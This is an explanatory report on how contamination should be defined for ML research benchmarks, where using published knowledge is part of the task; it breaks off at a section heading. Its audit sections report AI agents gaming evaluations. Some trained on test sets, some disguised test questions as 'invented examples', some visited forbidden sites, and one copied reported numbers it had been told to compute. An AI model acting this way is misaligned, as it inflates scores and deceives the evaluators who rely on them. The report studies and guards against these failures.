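# What counts as contamination when ML research tasks reward using published knowledge

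## Why does the usual idea of contamination not fit ML research tasks?

In machine learning (ML), contamination is exposure to information about a test that makes the score a poor guide to what the test is meant to measure. The familiar case is a language model whose training text included the exam questions and their answers. In newer tests called ML research benchmarks, AI systems train models, run experiments or replicate published papers. The tasks come from public competitions and published papers, and much of the work consists of using what others have published. A rule against training on the test therefore doesn't settle which published knowledge an AI system may use.

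According to the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, benchmarks have been the dominant way to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. OpenAI listed subsets of two of them, MLE-bench and PaperBench, under "AI Self-Improvement" in its system card (a safety report) for the model GPT-5.2-Codex, and listed MLE-bench under the same heading for GPT-5.5. Scores that come from remembered solutions would overstate how close AI is to automating research, but scores that exclude the benefit of everything the model had read would understate it, since reading is part of research.

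### From public text to research agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the numbers inside it after each batch to improve its predictions. This training teaches the model facts as well as grammar. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where the model can reproduce a run of training text exactly, from factual memorization, where it has absorbed the content and can use it in new settings. Users almost always want factual memorization.

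To study word-for-word recall separately from usable knowledge, the team generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, trained models on the mixture and tested them on the events. Models learned the facts better from varied documents than from bare structured lists, and the conditions that produced word-for-word recall were not always the same as those that produced usable knowledge. Solutions to popular competitions can also be retold in many posts, tutorials and comments, so a model may know a winning method well without being able to reproduce any one account of it.

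On its own, a language model only writes text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, running commands, reading files and reacting to the results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use the term "autonomous research agent" only for systems that choose their own next action in at least one stage of research. The program around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes one widely used scaffold, AIDE, which keeps a tree of candidate programs and has the model draft new ones, debug them and improve the most promising.

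### Why the rule works for a quiz

A test in machine learning estimates how well a model will do on cases that were not in its training data. If the test cases were in that data, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers, which is why *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) calls training on the test set "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation". The effect is easy to produce on purpose. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. A second copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks, averaged 53.3%.

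Under the usual definition, a benchmark is contaminated when its test items, usually with their answers, are in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this definition to four public models. The researchers gave the models a question from a benchmark and let them keep writing past the answer. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with solutions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers recovered 96.3% of the problems this way, each with its reference solution, and one still contained the original's typo. They then marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

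The adjusted score errs on the low side, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. But researchers know exactly which items to remove, because each quiz question is a separate piece of text they can search for. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for exact text search, flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, as contaminated in one large training corpus. Each question also has one stored answer, and knowing that the answer to question 67 is C doesn't help with any other question.

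### Two benchmarks made from public work

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from ML competitions on the website Kaggle. The organiser of a competition publishes a description of the problem, a scoring formula, a set of data with the right answers attached (the labels), and a second set without them. Entrants train a model on the first set and submit its predictions for the second. Kaggle ranks the entrants on a leaderboard and gives bronze, silver and gold medals to those near the top. Afterwards the winners often post a public write-up of how they solved the task, and many entrants publish their code.

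The MLE-bench team chose 75 of 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. Kaggle often keeps the original test labels private, so in most cases the team made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. An agent gets the description and the data, has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, and submits a file of predictions. The grader compares the submission's score with the original human leaderboard and awards any medal that rank would have earned. In competitions with 1,000 or more teams, bronze goes to the top 10% and silver to the top 5%. The main metric is the share of attempts that win any medal.

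Measuring against people in this way can give odd results. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams tied on a perfect score, so an agent scoring 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. The scaffold also matters a great deal. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle, and in 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose one. The best system in the original paper reached 16.9%. Two years later, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

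*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) consists of replication tasks based on 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of which the conference had selected for a talk or a spotlight. In each task, the agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write its own code that reproduces the paper's results when run from a clean start.

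Such work has no leaderboard, so it is graded with a rubric, a detailed marking scheme that the benchmark's builders wrote with an author of each paper. Each rubric is a tree that starts with a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and splits it into narrower ones until each can be marked pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements in total, covering whether the code is right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Every requirement has a weight, and a requirement that splits into others scores their weighted average. If two requirements have weights 3 and 1 and only the heavier one passes, their parent scores 75%. An AI judge does the marking, and the agent never sees the rubric.

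The best agent in the original paper averaged 21.0%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 33.7% for a newer system, AiScientist. People who had or were pursuing ML doctorates reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each.

### Where the definition gives out

Competent researchers are expected to know the literature, and so are agents. The Pro² system begins each task by searching the web and academic papers for model designs and training tricks that suit the problem, and Chen and colleagues present this as a strength of the method. It would be strange to credit an agent for finding a technique in a paper but penalise it for remembering the same technique from the same paper. Not knowing the field also counts against an agent. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia et al. (2026) ran agents on a benchmark of medical-imaging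 challenges, where most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in domain knowledge as well as weak engineering.

Yet the tasks come from that same literature. Chan and colleagues accept that a model may have trained on all of Kaggle's public material, including the solutions and the data they used to make their new test sets. The authors' own code is online for almost every paper in PaperBench. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes an agent tested on similar competitions, cautiously concludes that its scores measure performance given whatever public knowledge the model brings, not the ability to solve each task from scratch.

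The quiz rule can't separate a capable agent from one that merely recalls published solutions, whether "test material" is read broadly or narrowly. If it means anything public about the competition, almost any model trained on a recent crawl of the web has probably seen some for all 75 MLE-bench tasks. Marking every exposed task wrong, as with the leaked quiz questions, would then leave nothing to score. If it means only the test labels, a model that reproduces the winning program line by line counts as clean.

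Recent work has mostly widened the definition of contamination, because a model can learn a quiz answer from a paraphrase as well as from the original, and a search for exact text will miss the paraphrase. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts translations, discussions and solution write-ups. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) adds training data drawn from the same distribution as the test, even where no item overlaps. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes furthest, counting exposure to "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer". These precautions are reasonable for a quiz, but for a research task, the scientific literature itself is neighbouring information that points towards a good answer.

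Scores alone also cannot show whether agents benefited from published work in their training data. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that agents had more difficulty replicating more recently written papers. This would be expected if the models had been trained on older papers and the follow-up work on them, but it would be equally expected if ML papers had become more demanding.

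Chan and colleagues borrow a more promising definition from earlier work on detecting contamination, which treats it as performance that is artificially inflated and does not generalise. This shifts attention from what the model has read to whether its score reflects how well it would do on other tasks. It also explains why the quiz rule worked, since memorising the answer to one question does not help a model answer others. But some remembered research methods may generalise very well, and others hardly at all.

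### An invented competition

The rest of this report uses one made-up example. Some years ago, a group of hospitals ran a Kaggle competition to detect small fractures in wrist X-rays. They released 20,000 labelled images, and 1,200 teams took part. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen broken wrist as more likely to be broken than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The winners scored 0.960, the lowest bronze medallist scored 0.945, and a standard approach, carefully done, scores about 0.930. A benchmark has since adopted the competition, using 2,000 of the public images as its new test set. The competition is now the target task, meaning the task on which the benchmark scores an agent, and the agent might know any of five things about it.

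| What the agent might know | In the wrist competition | Use on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The test labels | Which of the 2,000 test images show a fracture | None |
| The winning code | The first-placed team's complete program, with all its settings | Little as it stands, though parts are reusable |
| The winning write-up | Crop each image to the joint before training, use high resolution, and give less weight to labels from one hospital that missed many fractures | Mixed |
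| Lessons from earlier related competitions | On hand and chest X-rays, cropping helped, and scores misled when images of one patient fell in both training and validation data | Considerable, for medical images |
| Textbook practice | Start from a network already trained on other pictures, hold back data for checking, average several models | Wide |

Using the test labels is clearly illegitimate. An agent that fills them in from memory has done no machine learning, and MLE-bench's rules forbid it. This is a realistic concern, because Chan and colleagues found in early experiments that a version of GPT-4 could continue the data file of a well-known Kaggle competition for several rows. Agents can clearly use textbook practice, since they would be poor ML engineers without it, and a benchmark that penalised it would not measure an ability that anyone wants.

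The disputed cases are the winning code, the write-up and the lessons from earlier competitions. Reciting the whole program looks much like copying the labels, yet most of its lines load images and train a standard network, much as a textbook would recommend. Experience from earlier competitions looks like ordinary expertise, unless one of them used images from the same hospitals. The write-up is the hardest to classify because it mixes two kinds of knowledge. The advice to crop is know-how, meaning knowledge that helps about equally on many tasks, including new ones. The tip about the careless hospital is a task-specific answer, with almost no value outside this competition. A model trained on the write-up may have absorbed both from the same paragraph. When its agent crops the images, the code will look the same whether it remembered the trick or worked it out from the X-rays.

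## Which recalled facts do existing benchmarks forbid, and which do they allow?

Most rules in ML research benchmarks cover what an agent does during its run, because this can be observed, while the finished code may not show whether a trick was remembered or rediscovered. An agent may have a fact about its target task because its model learned it in training, or because the agent looked it up during the run by searching the web or opening a file.

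*DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, treats look-ups and knowledge from training separately. To prevent look-ups, it runs each agent in a container with no network access except to the model provider, and it disguises the software project's identity. It can't remove what the model learned in training, so it only looks for signs of that knowledge, for example by comparing scores on older and newer source material.

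Looking up answers can spoil a test even if no model has trained on it. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent will get an inflated score if it finds the answer on the live web, even if the benchmark was clean when its builders finished it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts what agents find into three levels: pages about the benchmark, pages with the question or its context, and pages with the answer. It concludes that web-searching research agents score high partly because of leaked answers, and recommends that all agents search the same closed collection of documents.

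MLE-bench has two main rules about knowledge. An agent may not write predictions into its submission from its own knowledge of the world, and it may not view other people's solutions online. These rules and the benchmark's plagiarism check give the following results for the wrist-fracture competition.

| What the agent knows | If it looks this up during the run | If it remembers this from training |
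|---|---|---|
| The test labels | Forbidden | Forbidden to write them in as predictions |
| The winning score | No credit for quoting it | No credit for quoting it |
| An unusual setting from the winners' write-up | Forbidden | No rule |
| The winning code | Forbidden | Disqualified if the submission is too similar |
| The strategy of cropping to the joint | Forbidden if it comes from a solution | No rule |

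### Test labels

MLE-bench's rules require the agent to write a program that trains a separate model, and the predictions for the test images must come from that model. For a few competitions, including one on toxic comments, Chan and colleagues could use the original test set because its labels had become public. Those labels may also be in a model's training data.

To find breaches, the team had a second language model read the logs and code of every medal-winning run and check whether the agent wrote the submission by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to reach unauthorised resources. The checker marked 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as handwritten, but human reviewers found that all of these were false alarms. It could also miss a real breach, since an agent can use remembered labels indirectly, for instance to decide which of several trained models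 to submit.

Some newer benchmarks ban models trained on the test labels as well as the labels themselves. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents must build a cheap way to process a large workload, and the benchmark blocks web pages that expose the test labels or offer models trained on them. An AI judge then audited all 60 runs, with instructions to call a run contaminated if the agent had used a model trained even partly on the dataset. In practice this rule covers only models that the agent fetches, because the judge sees only the records of the run. Read literally, it could also cover the language model that drives the agent, which may well have been trained on a public dataset.

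A similar rule applies when the task is to train a language model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a small model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, and ten hours on one GPU to raise its score on a target test such as HumanEval. The agent may not train on the test data, alter the grading program or submit a different model. An AI judge reads the code and data from each run, and a flagged run gets the model's original score.

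One audit produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Most often, the agent had loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science exam ten times. In other cases, the agent had written the questions into its own scripts, supposedly as invented examples. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled some of these as exact copies of numbered test items, and in one case it added a suffix to the function names but left the problems unchanged.

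To train a model on test questions, an agent has to put them in the training data, so a judge that reads the scripts can catch this whether the agent copied the questions from a file or recalled them from its own training. Knowledge of the test can also help an agent obey the rules. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter containing more than 70 function names from HumanEval to remove any training example that matched.

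### Reported results

In a Kaggle competition, a published score is useful only as a target. An agent that knows the wrist competition's winners reached 0.960 has some idea of when to stop, but the grader scores only its predictions. In a replication task, the agent has to produce the reported number itself, so an agent that already knows the number might skip the experiment.

PaperBench gives the agent the whole paper, including the results, so it can't prevent copying by hiding them. Instead, the graders run the agent's code on a fresh machine after the attempt. Starace and colleagues added this step partly to separate real outputs from numbers that the agent had typed in. When the AI judge checks whether a result matches the paper, it sees the documentation, the main script, the script's log and any results files that the script created or changed during this run, but not results files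 left over from the attempt.

A script that only printed the paper's numbers would still produce a new file. It should fail the many requirements that the judge grades from the source code, but it might pass some of the requirements about results. Starace and colleagues say they cannot yet rule out such loopholes.

Hiding the published answer matters more when agents are graded only on the final number. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers. Most of the tasks were written by an author of the source paper. One easy task asks the agent to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. The grader accepts any number within a tolerance set by the source paper's authors. It does not do a clean re-run or mark the code, so the team removed the target values from the papers before giving them to the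 agents. The instructions also tell agents to compute every result and to return nothing if they fail.

These precautions were necessary for some models. When the team left the numbers in the papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.46 because it copied values it had been told to compute. GPT-5's score barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.16. The unmasked scores come from a single run of each model, so small changes mean little.

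A model can still remember a number that has been removed from the paper. To estimate how much the models remembered, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. Without code, an agent can't analyse a catalogue of stars, so a correct answer must come from memory or a good guess. The share of correct answers, which the team calls the memorization rate, ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 8.3% for o3.

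The team concluded that leakage was not a concern in its set-up, but cautioned that the rate is not a strict upper limit. For example, a model might remember a value too vaguely to state it, yet well enough to choose between two answers it has computed. The rate could also overstate memory, since someone who knows astrophysics can estimate certain quantities without having read the paper.

8.3% is not negligible for o3 either, since it scored only 16% with its tools. But subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because the instructions in the normal runs forbade guessing, and a model may also be able to compute the answers it can recall.

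A more direct test is to change the right answer. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) places agents in simulated laboratories based on published studies. Its builders changed the hidden truth in some of them without changing a word of the agent's briefing, so a remembered finding would now be wrong. Of the ten altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new truth in eight and got only the direction right in another. This is good evidence that the agents were relying on their own experiments. A similar test for an ML replication task would need data altered so that the published result no longer holds.

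Comparing tasks by date is easier. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published findings by designing and running experiments. If models were reciting findings, they should do better on papers that appeared before their training data ended. On the hard tasks, the agent running GPT-5 showed the reverse, averaging 22.6 on the earlier papers and 31.0 on the later ones. But on the easy tasks, an agent running the smaller o4-mini scored 58.9 on the earlier papers and 42.1 on the later ones. *FIRE-Bench* found no consistent advantage for older papers.

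*FIRE-Bench* also argues that an agent that has read the paper must still write code, run it and draw its conclusion from the output. That requirement makes it hard to get credit for quoting a finding, but it guards less against an agent that lets the remembered finding steer the analysis.

### Exact hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training a model. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the numbers inside the model. A good value can prevent many failed runs, and papers often report it only in an appendix.

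PaperBench's replication tasks specify the settings. The agent receives the paper's appendices, and a rubric may require it to fine-tune a model with "the hyperparameters in Section B.1", so an agent that chose its own settings would lose marks. PostTrainBench supplies no settings and lets agents choose freely. MLE-bench has no specific rule about settings, but an agent that opened a winner's write-up to find them would be viewing a solution.

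Suppose each training run in the wrist competition takes four hours, so an agent with 24 hours can do six. A common default learning rate is 0.001. The winners later published a paper whose appendix is the only place that recommends 0.00023 for these images at high resolution.

An agent's choice to start with 0.001 is almost no evidence of what it has read, since many tutorials use that value. Recall is a much better explanation if the agent starts with 0.00023 and tries nothing else. Suppose that one in 1,000 agents would pick that value without having seen the appendix, and that half of those that remember the appendix would use it. An agent that remembers the appendix is then 500 times as likely to choose 0.00023 as one that hasn't seen it (0.5 divided by 0.001).

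Remembering the winners' value mostly saves time. An agent that has never seen the appendix can try 0.01, 0.003, 0.001, 0.0003 and 0.0001, and it will probably find that 0.0003 works about as well as the winners' value. This search takes five runs, or 20 hours, and leaves time for one more. An agent that remembers the value needs one run and can use the other five for cropping the images or training more networks to average. This advantage would shrink if the limit were a week instead of a day. Recall would help much more if the best value lay far outside the usual range, because an ordinary search might never find it.

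The two values also differ in how well they transfer to other tasks. The default is a reasonable starting point for many networks and datasets, so it counts as know-how. The value 0.00023 suits one network, one image size and one set of X-rays, and may be a worse starting point than the default in another competition. It is close to a task-specific answer, even though the agent must still write the program and train the network to benefit from it.

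Existing rules do not make this distinction. If the winners' paper were a PaperBench task, the agent would find 0.00023 in the materials it received and might have to use it. Under MLE-bench's rules, the agent may not look the value up in the winners' solution, but may use it from memory. None of MLE-bench's checks would reveal whether the agent looked up the value or remembered it, because a single number barely affects a comparison of two programs.

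### Code and trained models

MLE-bench also disqualifies plagiarised submissions. Dolos, a program that teachers use to find copied homework, compares each submission with the 50 top public notebooks (documents that mix code and commentary) from the same competition. It breaks each file into small units of code, ignoring the names of variables and functions. It then fingerprints runs of 23 units and calculates what share of the fingerprints two files have in common. Any submission with a similarity above 60% to any notebook is disqualified and goes to a human for review.

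Chan and colleagues applied this check to every medal-winning submission and found none above the threshold. The comparison examines the finished program, so it can catch code that an agent remembers, which a search of the logs cannot. But it catches only fairly complete copying. If a submission and a notebook each had 1,000 fingerprints and shared 550, the score would be 55% and the submission would pass. The check would also miss code copied from a winner's program that is on GitHub but not among the 50 notebooks. A lower threshold would have raised more false alarms, because competitors' programs share a lot of standard code for loading data and training networks.

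PaperBench lets agents browse the web but blacklists certain sites for each paper, including the authors' own code and any other replications online. The same blacklists applied to the human participants. Starace and colleagues wanted to measure whether agents could write a complex experiment from scratch, because an earlier benchmark tested whether they could run existing research code.

A simple program searches the agent's logs for the blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews whatever it finds. The team found ten breaches in 646 runs and gave each of them a score of zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash was responsible for six, DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one, and all three were among the weaker models in the test. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, the highest-scoring agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, also had the most contamination flags, with 12 in 84 runs. The rules and the checks differ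 too much for a direct comparison, but an agent that does well at a task can evidently still break its rules.

An agent that remembers the authors' code doesn't need to visit the blacklisted page, so a search for web addresses won't detect the recall. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that models may have absorbed solutions in training. In 2025 they thought this unlikely to have affected their results because the papers, which date from 2024, were so recent, but that argument no longer covers current models. Their other argument holds up better. The authors' code often leaves out part of the paper and lacks the single script that PaperBench requires, so an agent that reproduced it perfectly would still have to supply what was missing.

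The ban on code is narrower in ReplicationBench. Its instructions forbid agents to download the paper's original source code but allow open-source libraries. This matches how scientists work, since astronomers aren't expected to write new code for basic statistics. But if the paper's method had been released as an open-source library, the agent might be allowed to use it.

Some benchmarks from 2026 avoid such judgements by forbidding nearly all outside resources. *1GC-7RC* (2026) sets seven research challenges on a single GPU and forbids internet access, extra software packages and, in all but one task, pretrained weights (the numbers inside a network that someone else has already trained). The builders check the logs, the files on disk and the agent's sequence of tool calls, and they disqualify runs that break the rules. The agent may still use anything its own language model learned in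 training.

A ban on outside help can also exclude ordinary good practice. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that beat the best recorded result on 11 of 20 tasks drawn from recent research. Its developers flagged five of these results. The most serious problem was direct access to test labels, followed by the use of contaminated outside data or models, and the mildest was an advantage from pretraining on a neighbouring field. Yet in the wrist competition, many human entrants would sensibly start from a network trained on other medical images.

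### High-level strategy

MLE-bench has no rule against using a recalled winning strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on discussions of winning solutions and adopted the main ideas, which might not help on new tasks. They admit that such reuse is hard to detect. For example, a program that copies the winners' idea of cropping X-rays to the joint may share hardly any code with their program.

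In 2024 the team tried to measure the effect in two ways, both using GPT-4o. The first test checked whether the model scored higher on competitions it was more familiar with. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the team measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to each token, given all the tokens before it. They calculated this on each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and score.

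For the second test, the researchers rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to disguise where they came from. They removed the competition's name, all mentions of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't strictly need. If GPT-4o had been recognising competitions and reciting stored solutions, this should have lowered its medal rate. It won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

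Together, these results are decent evidence that GPT-4o was not winning most of its medals by recognising a competition's name and pasting in a solution, but they don't rule out smaller effects. The standard errors of the two medal rates were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points (√(0.6² + 1.0²)), which gives a rough 95% range of −2.2 to +2.4 points for the benefit of the original descriptions. A benefit of 2.4 points would account for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

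The disguise also hid only some of the clues. A rewritten description of the wrist competition would still have to say that the task is to find fractures in X-rays, which might be enough for a model to recall cropping. The familiarity test is weak because two effects could cancel out. Popular competitions may have more discussion for a model to learn from, but they may also have stronger entrants, which makes their medals harder to win.

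GPT-4o may also have been too weak an agent to benefit from any winning strategies it recalled, since a strategy helps little if the agent can't get its program to run. With its best scaffold, it produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this more directly. They took the code from five papers published in 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. In some runs they gave an agent running GPT-5 a short description of the missing method's main idea, without code or hyperparameters.

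On a task about how AI systems learn from past experience, the agent's plan showed that it had understood the hint. But the data generator its method relied on never produced anything, and the agent scored 71, compared with the paper's 4,101. On a task about processing materials-science text, the run with the hint reached 83% of the paper's score, while the best run without it reached 49%. The hinted run still scored below the older method in the agent's starting code.

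These are single runs, but they suggest that the value of a remembered strategy depends on whether the agent can carry it out. A null result for GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about later systems, which win medals in most of the same competitions. Chan and colleagues made no guarantees about future models, and finding out whether the result still holds would require repeating their tests on current ones.

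ResearchGym is stricter than MLE-bench about looking up strategies. Its agents can search the literature and the web, but the web search returns only pages from before a cutoff in October 2024. The team also blocked 160 web addresses connected with the five papers, including copies of the papers and mentions of their code. After each run, an AI inspector checks the logs and file changes for signs of leaked data, invented results or tampering with the grader. To limit what models could know from training, Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably appeared after the training data of widely used models ended, though this protection weakens with every new model.

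At the other extreme, Rank and colleagues let agents in PostTrainBench look up any training method. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which is training a model on examples of good answers. Rank and colleagues expect early gains on the benchmark to be fairly easy because this technique is so common on the internet and therefore in training data. They do not count knowledge of it as contamination.

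The four benchmarks therefore differ in how they treat knowledge of the method that solves the task. PaperBench gives it to the agent, ResearchGym tries to hide it, and PostTrainBench lets the agent look it up. MLE-bench forbids the agent from reading it in someone else's solution, but not from remembering it.

### Filtering the training data

A benchmark's builders can control the agent's web access, but only the model's developer can control what the model learned beforehand. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes one attempt to do so. The developers compared data from the later stages of training with the questions in 30 benchmarks. They used two measures of similarity to find possible matches, and an AI judge then classified each match as harmless, a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method.

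The developers removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0%, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. They removed them partly because they use the same benchmarks to choose which version of a model to keep, so contamination could lead them to keep a worse one.

The category of leaked methods comes closer than anything else described here to a ban on remembering a strategy. It works when a training example closely resembles a particular test question. But for the wrist competition, the judge would have to decide whether a general tutorial that recommends cropping X-rays leaks the winning method, and a strict judge would delete much of what a medical-imaging specialist ought to know. The filter also covered only the later stages of training, while most Kaggle write-ups and research papers would probably appear in the web text used in the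 first stage.

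## Can contamination be defined by what a model would do without a given document?

For research tasks, a document's effect on a model may be a better guide to contamination than its resemblance to the test. The Nemotron developers removed training examples that resembled test questions, but a one-line forum comment can reveal the trick in a winning write-up while looking nothing like it. To measure a document's effect, a developer could train one model with the wrist competition's winning write-up and another without it, then see how much worse the second one does.

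### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. They wanted to separate common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, from details that a model could have learned from only one page. For a document x, they define counterfactual memorization as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

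| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | One training document |
| S | A random subset of the full collection of documents, D |
| x ∈ S, x ∉ S | The subset contains x, or does not |
| A(S) | The model that the training procedure A produces from S |
| M(A(S), x) | That model's performance on x, here the share of tokens in x that it predicts correctly from the text before them |
| E[…] | The average over many random subsets and over the chance element in training |

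A document's score is the average performance on it of models that trained on it, minus the average for models that didn't. If models predict 70% of a news report's tokens correctly after training on it and 50% otherwise, its score is 0.20. A standard software licence scores close to zero because the training data contains so many other copies that models predict it well either way.

Training one model with x and one without would not give a usable estimate, because training runs differ by chance and this noise would hide the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models gave an estimate for every document. The ranking of documents became stable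 with roughly 100 to 200 models.

Unusual text, such as an announcement in capital letters (0.65), scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Template-based reports on stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04.

### A worked example for a research task

This measure concerns performance on the document itself, whereas a benchmark measures performance on a task. Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which is the effect of training on x on the model's performance on some other text. Replacing that other text with a research task t gives the counterfactual effect of a document d:

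effect(d, t) = expected score on t with d in the training data − expected score on t without d

The expected score is an average over repeated training runs and repeated attempts by the agent. For MLE-bench, it could be the chance of winning a medal.

Suppose an agent has a 0.40 chance of a medal in the wrist competition. Its developer retrains the model without the write-up of the winning solution, and the chance falls to 0.25. The developer then runs both versions on sibling tasks, which are new, similar competitions, such as finding fractures in X-rays of elbows and ankles. Finally, the developer repeats the exercise, this time removing a textbook on image recognition instead of the write-up.

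| Document removed | Medal chance, wrist competition | Medal chance, sibling tasks | Loss specific to the wrist competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning write-up | 0.40 → 0.25 (a loss of 0.15) | 0.35 → 0.23 (a loss of 0.12) | 0.03 |
| The textbook | 0.40 → 0.10 (a loss of 0.30) | 0.35 → 0.05 (a loss of 0.30) | 0 |

Dependence on a document is not enough to make it a contaminant. The agent depends on the textbook twice as much as on the write-up, so by that test the textbook would be the worse contaminant, even though everything the agent gained from it also helps on new tasks. Only four-fifths of what the agent gained from the write-up helps on new tasks. That transferable 0.12 might come from the advice to crop the images, and the other 0.03 from the tip about the careless hospital.

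An evaluator who treated the whole write-up as contamination would correct the agent's medal chance from 0.40 to 0.25. Treating only the non-transferable part as contamination gives 0.37, which better indicates how the agent would do on a new competition compared with this one.

### Gains that don't generalise

The definition that Chan and colleagues use for MLE-bench already includes this condition. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, set it out formally. They compare a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on a similar reference benchmark. Because one may be harder, they use a group of other models to convert between the two scales. If a model's reference score would put it at the 70th percentile of the group, its expected score on the original is the group's 70th percentile there. The model is contaminated if

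S(M) − H(R(M)) > δ

where S(M) is model M's score on the original benchmark, R(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, H is the conversion and δ is the excess that the evaluator is willing to tolerate. In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, which converts to an expected 37% on the original. It actually gets 72%, an excess of 35 points.

To check the method, the team trained 61 usable models on test questions or paraphrases. It detected 98% of these models when the reference benchmark consisted of new questions of the same kind, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation (r² = 0.94). The method also works without access to the training data, and found an excess of 6.6 points for Llama-3-70b on a set of science questions.

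The result depends on the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues describe three kinds, which have rough equivalents in the wrist competition.

| Reference benchmark | Equivalent for the wrist competition | What a large excess suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The same X-rays with a disguised description | The agent recognised the wording |
| New questions from the same source | New wrist X-rays from the same hospitals | The agent remembered the test labels |
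| Another benchmark for the same skill | X-rays of other joints from other hospitals | The agent's knowledge is specific to this competition |

Chan and colleagues' experiment with disguised descriptions belongs in the top row, which covers the crudest kind of contamination. An agent that remembers to give less weight to one hospital's labels would keep its advantage with a new description or with new images from the same hospitals, and would lose it only in the bottom row.

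The bottom row is also the hardest to interpret. Phi-2, a small model, scored 36 points higher on the maths benchmark GSM8k than its result on another maths test, MathQA, predicted. The team suspects the format caused the gap, since models can write out their reasoning on GSM8k but must choose an answer immediately on MathQA. Similarly, an agent might do worse on elbows just because its usual methods suit wrists better.

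The choice of sibling tasks also changes the 0.03 in the worked example. If the sibling tasks used X-rays from the same hospitals, the tip about labels would help there too, and the specific part would shrink towards zero. If the sibling tasks were text-classification competitions, cropping would be useless and nearly the whole 0.15 would count as specific. Evaluators therefore have to decide what range of tasks a score should predict before they can calculate how much of it is contamination.

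Another limitation of ConStat is that it measures inflation relative to the other models in the comparison, so if all of them were trained on the winning write-up, none of their scores will look inflated. It also can't identify the document responsible. Retraining a model without the write-up can, in principle, reveal the inflation and trace it to that document.

### Copies and retellings

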